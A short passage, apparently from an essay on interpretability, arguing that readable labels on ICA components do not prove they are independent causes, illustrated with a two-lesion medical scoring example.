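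Good labels also don't show that ICA has found independent causes. Autoencoder directions are often readable too, but many of them differ from ICA's. If a layer holds no more causes than it has dimensions, two different complete sets of directions cannot both be its causes. In the example with two lesions, a doctor could easily label the components "severity", "haemorrhages" or "both lesions", and each label would be accurate. But "first lesion +5, second lesion +1" implies that treating only the second lesion would lower the score by one point, while "both lesions, +6" doesn't indicate how much of the score would remain.
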